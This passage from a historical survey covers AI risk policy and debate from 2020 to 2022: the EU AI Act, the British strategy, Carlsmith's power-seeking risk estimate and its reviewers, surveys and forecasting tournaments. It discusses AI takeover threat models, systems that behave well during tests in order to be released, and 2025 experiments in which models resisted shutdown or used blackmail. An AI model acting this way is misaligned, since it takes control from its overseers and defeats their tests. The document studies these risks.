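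Atkinson also claimed that existing law was enough. He pointed out that nobody had needed special laws for mainframe computers, and that a company cannot escape discrimination law by using AI. In the European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020), which drew 1,215 responses, 42 per cent wanted new legislation, 33 per cent thought existing law might have gaps, and 3 per cent thought it fully sufficient. Only 11 per cent of large companies wanted new legislation. The respondents were volunteers, so their answers may not reflect wider opinion, and the unpopularity of Atkinson's view among them does not show that it was wrong.

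According to the White Paper, general EU safety law covered products but not services, it was unclear whether the law covered software sold on its own, and it dealt mainly with dangers present at the time of sale. Unlike a mainframe, some AI systems could keep learning after delivery and become dangerous in new ways.

His best argument was that nobody in 1995 could have written good rules for social media, which did not exist yet, and that governments still had plenty of time to act later. Europe soon provided an example, because the law that the Commission drafted in 2021 had no provisions for general-purpose systems such as the one behind ChatGPT, which appeared 19 months later. But the signers had asked the Commission to plan for more general systems, so the example also shows that their advice was good and that lawmakers found it hard to follow.

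Atkinson wanted governments to follow an "innovation principle", under which they let a new technology spread and add safeguards where necessary, provided its risks are "modest and not irreversible". Most of the signers could probably have accepted that principle for recommendation software, but not for a technology that might permanently take control away from people, because an existential catastrophe is irreversible by definition. This was the real disagreement, but the letter did not mention such a catastrophe, so Atkinson never had to argue that it was impossible.

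He also objected that the signers had presented themselves as experts and their opponents as representatives of interests, even though an opponent such as a think tank might simply want faster growth. This complaint about tone was reasonable. The signers did not claim that all AI researchers agreed with them, but writing "as experts" implied it, and 120 signatures cannot show what a field believes. Finally, he repeated his 2016 warning that such fears would discourage investment, but investment kept rising.

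### The rights groups' red lines

In January 2021 a different set of campaigners wrote to the Commission. Statewatch (2021) published the letter, which European Digital Rights, a network of digital-rights groups, had coordinated. Its 61 signatories were organisations, including Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and the AI Now Institute. They wanted "red lines", meaning legal bans or limits, in five areas:

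- facial recognition and other biometric surveillance in public places
- border and migration control, where governments had tested supposed lie detectors
- social scoring and decisions about welfare benefits
- software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will commit them
- software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending

Nearly all their examples were of systems that governments had already tested or used, such as a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud and a Polish one for profiling unemployed people. Their letter contains nothing about future systems becoming more general. A legislator could have granted both their request and that of the Future of Life Institute, whose letter contains nothing about borders or the police.

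The rights groups' request was much easier to turn into law, because an official could decide on each item in the list. It also had some public support. A complete ban on remote biometric identification in public spaces was the choice of 28 per cent of those who answered the Commission's question about it, including 55 per cent of those who replied as private citizens.

### The EU's AI Act

The Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021. According to *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), it combined prohibitions with a system of checks adapted from product-safety law. The rights groups got part of what they wanted. The draft banned social scoring by public authorities and restricted police use of live facial recognition, with exceptions. It treated most of the groups' other examples as high-risk but legal.

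The Future of Life Institute's request fared worse. The draft classified systems by their "intended purpose" and had no provisions for systems without one. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021) explained the problem that August in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission’s Proposal for a Regulation*. If a company adapted a general language model such as GPT-3 to help make medical decisions, a high-risk use, it was unclear whether the company or OpenAI would have to meet the Act's requirements. The company might not know how OpenAI had trained the model, and OpenAI might not know what the company was using it for. Clarke and colleagues urged the Commission to settle this before such systems dominated the market.

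That same month, the Future of Life Institute asked for the Act to cover future risks. According to *Literature note on Future of Life, "FLI Position Paper"*, it supported the request with evidence that GPT-3 often linked Muslims with violence, again an example of present harm.

Over the next three years the EU's institutions changed their position several times:

| Date | Text | Treatment of general-purpose AI |
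|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | Commission's draft | No provisions |
| November 2021 | Slovenian proposal in the Council | Outside the Act unless combined with a high-risk use |
| May 2022 | French proposal in the Council | New articles of its own |
| December 2022 | Council's agreed position | An article setting out duties |
| June 2023 | Parliament's position | An article on "foundation models" |
| 2024 | Final Act | Separate rules, stricter for models with "systemic risk" |

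The Council represents the member states' governments, which take turns to chair it. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) quotes the first version's reasoning that a system able to translate, answer questions and recognise images has no intended purpose. Although the relevant article of the draft mostly exempted general AI, some longtermists, who consider improving the long-run future a key moral priority, were pleased. A post on a forum for effective altruists, *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, welcomed the fact that regulating general AI was "on the table" for the first time.

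The French text, which the Council of the EU (2022) circulated in May 2022, reversed the approach. Campaigners had asked for this change since 2020, but the legislative texts don't show how much their requests contributed. The French text came six months before ChatGPT, so the chatbot cannot have been the original reason for the rules, though it probably made them stricter. According to *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023), people had rarely used the term "general purpose AI" before the EU began work on the Act, and one proposed definition was so broad that it might have included linear regression, a standard method of fitting a line to data.

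Governments and companies lobbied against the rules as well. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) describes how President Macron of France openly sought exemptions for open-source developers such as the French company Mistral. The final Act nevertheless contains separate rules for general-purpose models. *The Dilemma of Uncertainty Estimation for General Purpose AI* (2024) explains that the Act identifies models with systemic risk by the computing power used to train them. The threshold is 10^25 arithmetic operations. Belfield and colleagues had asked in 2020 only that developers record how much computing power they used in training.

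An explanatory passage in the final Act goes further than the 2020 letter. It lists risks that developers should consider, including models that copy themselves and loss of control over models that are not aligned with human intent. The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. In May 2026, the Council confirmed a deal to simplify the Act, mainly changing other parts such as the duties for high-risk systems, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026).

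MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported that in November 2025 scientists objected when the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, said that AI would reach human-level reasoning the following year. They thought the Commission expected too much of AI and that she was relying on the marketing of technology executives. Her forecast has held up fairly well in mathematics, where AI has since answered questions that people had been unable to answer for decades.

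### The British strategy

The British government was the most explicit. Its *National AI Strategy*, published in September 2021, said the government took "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" seriously. Five years earlier, the Obama White House had concluded that such worries should have little effect on policy.

Ministers also wrote that concern about systems not aligned with human aims was "by no means restricted to the fringes of the field". They cited the 2016 article in which Dafoe and Russell had answered Etzioni. The article shows that a leading researcher was worried, but it gave only one side of an argument, and a survey would have been better evidence of what the field thought. In the same passage, ministers observed that AI's promises had always remained "about 20 years away", and that AI could transform society long before any system "wakes up", though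 safety researchers had been trying since at least 2014 to explain that they were not worried about machines waking up.

The government promised three things:

1. The Office for AI, the unit in charge of AI policy, would coordinate work across government to assess long-term safety and risks. This would include checking whether government had enough technical expertise.
2. Officials would work with the security services, the armed forces and leading researchers on how to anticipate and prevent catastrophic risks.
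3. Within about six months, the government would set up teams to look ahead for developments in AI safety.

These promises take up very little of a long document about investment, skills and growth. Ministers also said they would build "the most pro-innovation regulatory environment in the world". They gave no budget for the safety work and no test of whether it had succeeded.

The government had planned to publish proposals for regulation in early 2022, but did not publish the full version until March 2023. It mentioned existential risk from AGI as an example of a low-probability, high-impact danger, but proposed no new law to deal with it. Later that year Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, and founded the AI Safety Institute. Now called the AI Security Institute, it tests leading models for dangerous behaviour, which is close to what the government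 had promised in 2021. ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023 probably did more than the strategy to bring about the institute, but the strategy meant that officials already had a published commitment to build on when ministers became interested.

### The United Nations and the US Congress

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, published *Our Common Agenda* in the same month as the British strategy. He proposed regular UN reports on catastrophic and existential risks of every kind. He wrote only briefly about AI. He suggested that a "Global Digital Compact" between countries might promote regulation to keep AI in line with shared values, and he wanted limits on autonomous weapons. He did not discuss machines escaping human control.

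The member states adopted the compact in September 2024, at a summit that Guterres had proposed in the report. They agreed to create an international scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments to discuss how to govern the technology. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025, but neither can impose rules on a company or a country.

In Washington, Senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act in June 2022. It required the government to assess the risk of disasters that could set back civilisation or end it, and to plan how to keep people alive if one happened. The senators defined existential risk as the potential for human extinction. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition, which also covers a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines. The senators named pandemics,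 nuclear war, asteroids, supervolcanoes and severe climate change, but included AI only under "emerging technologies".

Congress passed the measure as part of the annual defence bill, and President Biden signed it in December 2022, about three weeks after the release of ChatGPT. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, carried out the assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024. The assessment covered the five dangers that Congress had named and a sixth, artificial intelligence.

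## 2020 to 2022: estimates of the probability of catastrophe

A few researchers, most of them close to effective altruism, estimated the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in these years. The governments that wrote about the risk did not. The researchers' figures are degrees of belief, and Open Philanthropy explained how to read such numbers in its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, a form for reviewers of a report on AI. In its example, someone can win 10,000 dollars either if Kanye West becomes the next president or if a ten-sided die lands on 1. If she prefers to bet on the die, she thinks West's chance is below 10 per cent.

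Ord reached his figure of one in ten by multiplying two probability estimates. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher at Open Philanthropy, multiplied six estimates and gave reasons for each, so that other people could see exactly where they disagreed with him.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated the chance that misaligned AI would permanently take power from people by 2070. He chose that date because he and many of his readers could expect to live to see whether he was right. He relied less than earlier writers on the idea of an intelligence explosion or of a single machine taking over the world.

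His argument is about what he called APS systems, which have three properties:

- *Advanced capability.* They outperform the best people at tasks that bring great power, such as science, military strategy or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning.* They make plans and carry them out in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness.* Their model is accurate enough to show what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

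Each of his probabilities assumes that the earlier premises are true:

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
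| 4. Some systems in use seek power in ways that cause over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith based the first figure on expert opinion and Open Philanthropy's investigations, and invited readers to substitute their own estimates. For the second figure, he assigned a 20 per cent chance to collections of specialised programs doing the important work without planning much or understanding power.

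He found the third premise, which concerns alignment, hard to judge. Developers reward behaviour they can measure but do not directly choose the objective a system ends up with, so a perfectly safe system might be very hard to build. But a system only has to avoid seeking power in the situations it meets, and punishing every visible attempt during training might do much to prevent this. Tests should also catch many failures, unless the system behaves well during them in order to be released.

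For the fourth premise, he expected smaller accidents to warn people first, but he doubted that every developer would respond, given how countries had handled climate change. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is still very far from the end of human control, so he gave the fifth premise only 40 per cent.

He asked readers to hold all these numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 0.1 to about 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent depending partly on his mood. He also had doubts about the whole exercise, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and the people he talked to most about AI were friends and colleagues who were already worried. But the 5 per cent leaves out any takeover in which one of the premises is false, for which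 he would have added a percentage point or two.

In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to more than 10 per cent. The note gives no new figures for the premises, but doubling the third to 80 per cent would have been enough to produce the increase. Other researchers continued to use his list of premises, and *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) has a table that matches its own claims to them.

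### Twelve reviews

Open Philanthropy asked outsiders to review the draft and published twelve of the reviews, a few of them a year or more later. Their figures, in per cent, are:

| Reviewer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nate Soares, MIRI | 85 | 100 | 90 | 95 | 95 | 100 | over 77 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, AI forecaster | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Eli Lifland, forecaster | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
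| Ben Levinstein, philosopher | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Neel Nanda, alignment researcher | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| *Carlsmith, for comparison* | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Christian Tarsney, philosopher | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
| David Wallace, philosopher | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | – | 2 |
| Anonymous software engineer | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
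| Leopold Aschenbrenner, economist | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Ben Garfinkel, AI governance researcher | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Anonymous computer scientist | over 99 | 50 | – | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| David Thorstad, philosopher | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |

The highest estimate is almost four million times the lowest. The median is just under 3 per cent, a little below Carlsmith's own figure, but the mean is about 17 per cent because Soares and Kokotajlo gave much higher estimates. Neither average reflects wider opinion, since Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask. One reader was surprised at the lack of mainstream machine-learning researchers among those asked.

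Changing one or two of Carlsmith's figures and leaving the rest alone shows which disagreements matter most:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 5.1% |
| Premise 1 rises from 65% to 95% | 7.5% |
| Premise 3 falls from 40% to 15%, Garfinkel's figure | 1.9% |
| Premise 3 rises from 40% to 75%, Lifland's figure | 9.6% |
| Premises 3 and 5 rise to 75% and 80%, Lifland's figures | 19% |
| Premises 3 and 5 fall to 0.1% and 0.5%, Thorstad's figures | 0.00016% |

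Progress since 2021 makes Carlsmith's 65 per cent for the first premise look low, but even certainty about it would raise the total only to 7.9 per cent. Someone can therefore be sure that very powerful AI is coming and still think a catastrophe unlikely. Different estimates for the third and fifth premises, on how hard alignment is and whether people could recover from failures, could change the total far more.

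### Whether multiplying gives too low an answer

Soares ran MIRI, the institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he praised the report and agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent, but thought the method made the figure much too low. He argued that people like to seem uncertain, so they avoid giving any step a probability near 100 per cent. If they give each step about 50 per cent, the product is about 1.6 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three, whatever the subject. Carlsmith's 5 per cent falls between the two, and Soares suspected that it mostly reflected the number of steps. He called this mistake the multi-stage fallacy.

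Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is valid if each one correctly assumes that the earlier steps have happened, but that assumption is difficult to make. Suppose two steps each look 50 per cent likely. If they are independent, the chance of both is 25 per cent. If a single cause, such as general human incompetence, makes both happen or neither, the chance of both is 50 per cent. In that case, a forecaster who learns that the first step has happened should raise the probability of the second to 100 per cent, and few people adjust that far.

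Soares showed the effect in reverse by breaking survival into steps. In his example, people survive only if they have at least 20 years to prepare (50 per cent), alignment is fairly easy (75 per cent) and researchers take it seriously and handle it competently (60 per cent), which makes the chance of survival only 22.5 per cent. These were not his own estimates, but they show how much the result depends on whether survival or catastrophe is the outcome that requires every condition to be met.

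Carlsmith had expected some of this criticism. His appendix has a version of the argument with three premises, to which he gave probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 per cent. These also multiply to about 5 per cent, although he admitted that he was used to his earlier answer by then. He replied to Soares that some predictions are unlikely because they depend on many things all happening, such as a person winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning while a shark is eating him. He also thought people might survive without meeting all three of Soares's conditions, since researchers might solve the problem in less than 20 years if it turned out to be easy.

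Lifland made a related complaint, that Carlsmith's premises encourage readers to imagine one system or one group of systems, and so to forget how many developers there may be. If ten developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 65 per cent. Lifland compared the future to a board game, in which good players look for positions from which they can expect to win. In this comparison, humanity's winning position is one in which nobody anywhere will release a dangerous system. Carlsmith agreed that reaching such a position was important, but thought that estimating humanity's chances of a good future would bring in too many other subjects, such as misuse and risks unrelated to AI.

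A later exercise gives the complaint some support. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had 21 superforecasters (people with an excellent record in short-range forecasting competitions) review the report. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023) gives their medians for the six premises as 80, 90, 58, 25, 5 and 40 per cent, which multiply to 0.2 per cent. When they estimated the overall probability directly, their median was 1 per cent. The product of the medians does not have to equal the median overall estimate, so this does not prove a bias. But Kokotajlo's and Soares's figures also multiply to less than their stated overall probabilities: 44 per cent against 65 for Kokotajlo, and 69 against 77 or more for Soares. If there is a bias, it is much too small to explain the difference between Soares's estimate and the superforecasters'.

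Much of that gap comes from different expectations about how society would respond to warnings. Soares thought that society would fail to act on them, as he believed it had after the coronavirus pandemic, which cost about ten trillion dollars and did not lead to a worldwide ban on research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but pointed to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, much smaller disasters that did change how countries treated nuclear power. He thought that an AI system that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would lead to research bans and even threats of war. Soares accepted that this might happen, but he expected a system capable of killing 50 million people to be capable of killing everyone.

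### Doubts about power-seeking

In his answers on Open Philanthropy's form, Garfinkel said the report was clearer than almost anything else on the subject, but he found its claims about instrumental convergence the least convincing part. He accepted that most possible objectives would reward seeking power, but not Carlsmith's further claim that a system with slightly wrong objectives would therefore probably seek power.

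One of his examples is a robot that learns from human feedback not to hurt anyone and not to walk through a door marked as a fire exit. The training building has only one such door. In a new building, the robot still hurts no one but walks through the fire exits, because it has learned to avoid only that particular door. It is misaligned but does not seek power. In another example, trainers teach a toy car to keep its engine off. By the usual argument, most objectives would favour turning the engine on, because that would open up many more possible futures for the car. But training the car to stay still is easy, and giving it a thousand more speeds does not make the training harder.

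Garfinkel also rejected the comparison with human evolution. He argued that people seek power partly because violence often benefited their ancestors, whereas no sensible developer would reward a household assistant for murder. He thought trainers would have to approve a long series of increasingly alarming behaviours before an assistant tried to seize power. Carlsmith replied that he was more worried about trainers rewarding good behaviour done for bad reasons, such as a system cooperating now to gain power later. He conceded that this was "a pretty specific kind of story", and said he would feel much better if he knew it would never happen.

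Garfinkel compared two ways in which a product can fail. Crashing is a natural way for an aeroplane to fail, and preventing it takes great effort. Trousers could explode if someone filled the pockets with gunpowder, but no normal way of making trousers leads to that. He thought it was an open question whether an AI that kills everyone would be more like the crashing aeroplane or the exploding trousers. The shutdown and blackmail experiments of 2025 suggest that ordinary training does produce some power-seeking. This makes the trousers a worse comparison than they were in 2021, though the models' behaviour was very far from conquest.

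The other sceptical reviewers had different reasons for their low figures. Thorstad wanted a positive argument for instrumental convergence, which he later wrote about at length, and doubted that any loss of power would be permanent. His *Blog update* lists three later posts on Carlsmith's report, part of a series on exaggerated risks. His estimate of 0.00002 per cent depends almost entirely on two very small numbers, and 0.1 per cent for the third premise is hard to defend when informed people disagree so much about it. If he had given that premise even 5 per cent, his overall estimate would have been fifty times as high.

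Wallace suspected that nobody could build such capable systems without first understanding their goals, and doubted that developers would teach those goals through anything as crude as training data. Developers have since built very capable systems in much that way, and still have only a limited understanding of the systems' goals. Aschenbrenner thought people would correct most failures with help from other AI systems, and that a system that escaped correction would probably have values only subtly different from human ones. He pointed out that China was already a power-seeking agent, with the brains of 1.4 billion people and the second-largest military. He put the chance of advanced AI by 2070 at only 25 per cent, but in 2024 he argued in a widely read essay that AGI by 2027 was plausible.

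The superforecasters' written arguments did not persuade Carlsmith, and he did not move far towards their view. He did become somewhat more sceptical of his own reasoning, because he would have raised his estimate if they had agreed with him, so to be consistent he had to lower it a little when they did not.

### Surveys of risk researchers

Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected that Carlsmith's estimate of 5 per cent was far too low, since it implied 95 per cent confidence that no such catastrophe would happen. He also claimed that at least 80 per cent of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10 per cent. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, offered to bet against him, and Bensinger decided to ask the researchers.

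Another survey of risk researchers, conducted by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett in August 2020, also came out in June 2021.

| | Bensinger | Clarke, Carlier and Schuett |
|---|---|---|
| People asked | About 117, at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and research centres in Oxford and Berkeley | 135, at a wider range of safety and governance groups, without OpenAI or DeepMind |
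| Replies | 44 (38%) | 75 (56%) |
| Risk in question | A drastically worse future because of (a) too little technical safety research, or (b) AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended | Any existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse |
| Median answer | (a) 20%, (b) 30% | 10% |
| Mean answer | (a) 30%, (b) 40% | 23% |

Bensinger was mostly right, since at least half his respondents gave 20 per cent or more on the first question, but the results fell somewhat short of his prediction. The difference between the surveys is more puzzling. Clarke and his co-authors asked about a broader set of disasters, so their figures should have been higher than Bensinger's, but they were lower.

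MIRI staff account for part of the difference between the two surveys. Five of Bensinger's respondents said they worked at MIRI, compared with one in the other survey, and the five's mean answer to the second question was 80 per cent. But excluding them lowers Bensinger's mean only from 40 to about 35 per cent. The form of the question may also have mattered. Clarke and his co-authors offered a list of possible answers, with fourteen options below 10 per cent and only two above 90, which could make a low answer look normal. Bensinger let people write any number, but many of them knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high.

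Neither survey can show what AI researchers in general believed. People who think a risk is negligible rarely choose a career in reducing it, and those who agree to fill in a survey about it may care more about it than their colleagues. Carlsmith made this point to Bensinger, saying that safety researchers were not in the same position as the UN's climate panel. There may also be pressure to give lower estimates. One researcher admitted giving unusually low figures in conversation with people whom high ones might put off.

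Clarke and his co-authors also asked about the next 50 years. The median answer was 5 per cent, the same as Carlsmith's first estimate for nearly the same period. The match is partly a coincidence, because Carlsmith's figure covers only power-seeking AI and theirs includes misuse.

### The persuasion tournament

The surveys did not test respondents' forecasting skill or require them to defend their answers. In 2022 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research had first identified superforecasters, helped organise a competition that attempted to do both.

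Ordinary forecasting competitions reward people whose predictions come true. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) explained that this works badly for existential risk, because feedback comes slowly and nobody knows which short-term events are good signs of long-term ones. A correct prediction of extinction also could not be rewarded. The organisers therefore rewarded accuracy on questions that would soon have answers. For long-term questions, they rewarded people who correctly predicted what other skilled forecasters would say. They also gave credit for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

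According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or other relevant subjects took part. They began in June and stopped changing their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT's release. Over four stages, participants made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, joined teams of both superforecasters and experts, and then looked at what other teams had concluded. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

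The median forecasts about AI were:

| Event | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| The same, by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| The same, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The specialists thought extinction about eight times as likely as the superforecasters did. Both groups ranked AI as the most likely cause. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* suggests one reason is that a pandemic might not reach remote islands, while an AI system could deliberately hunt down survivors.

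The same article compares the totals for all causes, about 1 and 6 per cent, with Ord's one in six. That is misleading, because Ord was estimating existential catastrophe, which people can survive. The organisers counted an outcome as extinction only if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. A forecaster who expected machines to rule permanently over billions of living people could have answered zero. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent is therefore not directly comparable with Carlsmith's 5 per cent either, although *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) treats it as an estimate of existential risk.

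The organisers had hoped that people with opposing views would persuade each other, but most did not, and months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Some of the AI specialists had come to the tournament through effective altruism, so it shared the surveys' selection problem. The superforecasters had a record of accuracy on questions about the next year or two, but nobody has such a record for forecasts eighty years ahead.

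The organisers later brought together a concerned group and a sceptical group to find out why they still disagreed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group would change their minds mostly because of how alignment research turned out. The sceptics would change theirs if lethal new technologies appeared or if AI systems sought power and did harm. Faster progress or larger economic effects would not have changed either group's view much. The groups disagreed less about longer periods, so some sceptics' doubts were more about when a catastrophe would happen than whether it would. The tournament's figures fit this, since the specialists' forecast of mass death from AI is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but less than six times for 2100.

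By the middle of 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Both groups had badly underestimated AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what actually happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
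| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts were less wrong, giving these outcomes an average probability of 24.6 per cent, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7 per cent. But four questions about the same trend amount to little more than one test, and the experts were no more accurate than the superforecasters over all 38 questions. For example, they were even more optimistic than the superforecasters about the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity. Typical members of both groups were also less accurate than a simple forecast of no change, partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

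The Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-run risk. The most accurate quarter of forecasters were not clearly more or less worried than the rest. The superforecasters' mistake about the speed of AI also does not show that they were wrong about extinction. The superforecasters who reviewed Carlsmith's report in 2023 put the chance of advanced AI by 2070 at 80 per cent, higher than his own figure, and were sceptical mainly about what would happen afterwards.

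The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts gave it 9 per cent.

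## 2021 and 2022: objections from AI ethics and from critics of longtermism

Carlsmith's reviewers and the tournament's forecasters disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was. Other critics in these years asked why the question received so much money and attention, who benefited, and whose values it reflected. Many of them also doubted that superintelligence was near, but most of their arguments would still apply if it were.

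### The dangers of large language models

In March 2021, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the best-known AI ethics paper of the period, asked whether language models could be too big. It does not discuss extinction. Emily Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Timnit Gebru had jointly led Google's ethical AI team. According to Science for the People's *Stochastic Parrots*, Google fired Gebru nine days before a conference accepted the paper, after she refused to take her name off it. Google described her departure as a resignation. It later dismissed the team's other leader, Margaret Mitchell, who is listed on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell".

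Bender and colleagues put environmental harm first. By one estimate, training a single model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while an average person is responsible for about five tonnes a year. This was an extreme case. A single training run of Google's widely used BERT model took about as much energy as a flight across America. Their main concern was that the harm would fall on people the models didn't serve. Rising seas and floods threatened people in the Maldives and Sudan, but nobody was building comparable models in Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

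Bender and colleagues also argued that more data does not mean more diverse data. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men. Another data set excluded every page containing any of about 400 "bad words", mostly about sex, which would also have removed pages written by and for gay and transgender people. They also feared "value-lock", in which models trained on old text keep old attitudes in circulation after society has changed. Longtermists use a similar term, "lock-in", for a future in which one set of values becomes permanent.

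A "stochastic parrot" is a system that strings words together according to how they usually combine, "without any reference to meaning". People read meaning into fluent text anyway, and Bender and colleagues thought much of the harm would come from this. For example, Israeli police had arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Extremists could use GPT-3 to fill a recruiting forum with imaginary supporters. Models could also leak personal information from their training data, or produce insults and stereotypes that later models would learn from.

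The paper also makes a distraction argument, in which language models themselves are the distraction. Roughly a quarter of the papers sampled from three leading conferences since 2018 cited BERT, and Bender and colleagues thought that researchers were wasting effort on beating tests of understanding with systems that understood nothing. That judgement looks worse now that descendants of these models settle open questions in mathematics. The harms the paper describes depend on it much less, because a mistranslation can get someone arrested whether or not the software understood the message, and people find more fluent text easier to trust.

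### The critics of longtermism

Émile Torres, a philosopher who then published as Phil Torres, had defended longtermism in a 2017 book and been a visiting scholar at CSER, the Cambridge research centre on existential risk. In 2021, Torres attacked longtermism in two essays, *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in Current Affairs in July and *Against longtermism* in Aeon in October. In the Aeon essay, Torres called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today".

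That December, two researchers inside the field published a more measured critique. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp at CSER. Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, called the study of global catastrophes "vital" but objected to what they named the techno-utopian approach. It combines three beliefs:

- *Transhumanism.* Technologically enhanced successors to humanity could live much better lives than people do.
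- *Total utilitarianism.* The right act is the one that produces the most well-being in total, so adding happy people makes the world better.
- *Strong longtermism.* In at least some situations, people ought to choose whatever is best for the very long-run future.

Gebru published her own criticism in Wired on 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. She argued that effective altruism was promoting a dangerous kind of AI safety. Billionaires such as Musk, Thiel, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried had paid for work on "beneficial" AGI, and she thought their money had steered the whole field in ways that harmed marginalised people. OpenAI and Anthropic, both founded with money from people worried about AI, were building the large language models that she and Bender had warned about.

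These critics claimed that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, that it serves companies and rich donors, that the moral theory behind it discounts people alive now, and that the community promoting it is narrow and closed to criticism. Any of these claims could be true without the others.

### Distraction from present harms

Many others shared this worry. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, published in August 2022, an interviewee from the arts and humanities said that Tegmark's and Bostrom's books told wonderful stories, which made AGI easy to talk about, but that this did not make AGI the greatest risk.

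*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) considers a version of this claim in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. For this version to be true, hype must have increased, talk of extinction must have caused the increase, and the increase must have left less attention for present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the investment then made more people worry about extinction.

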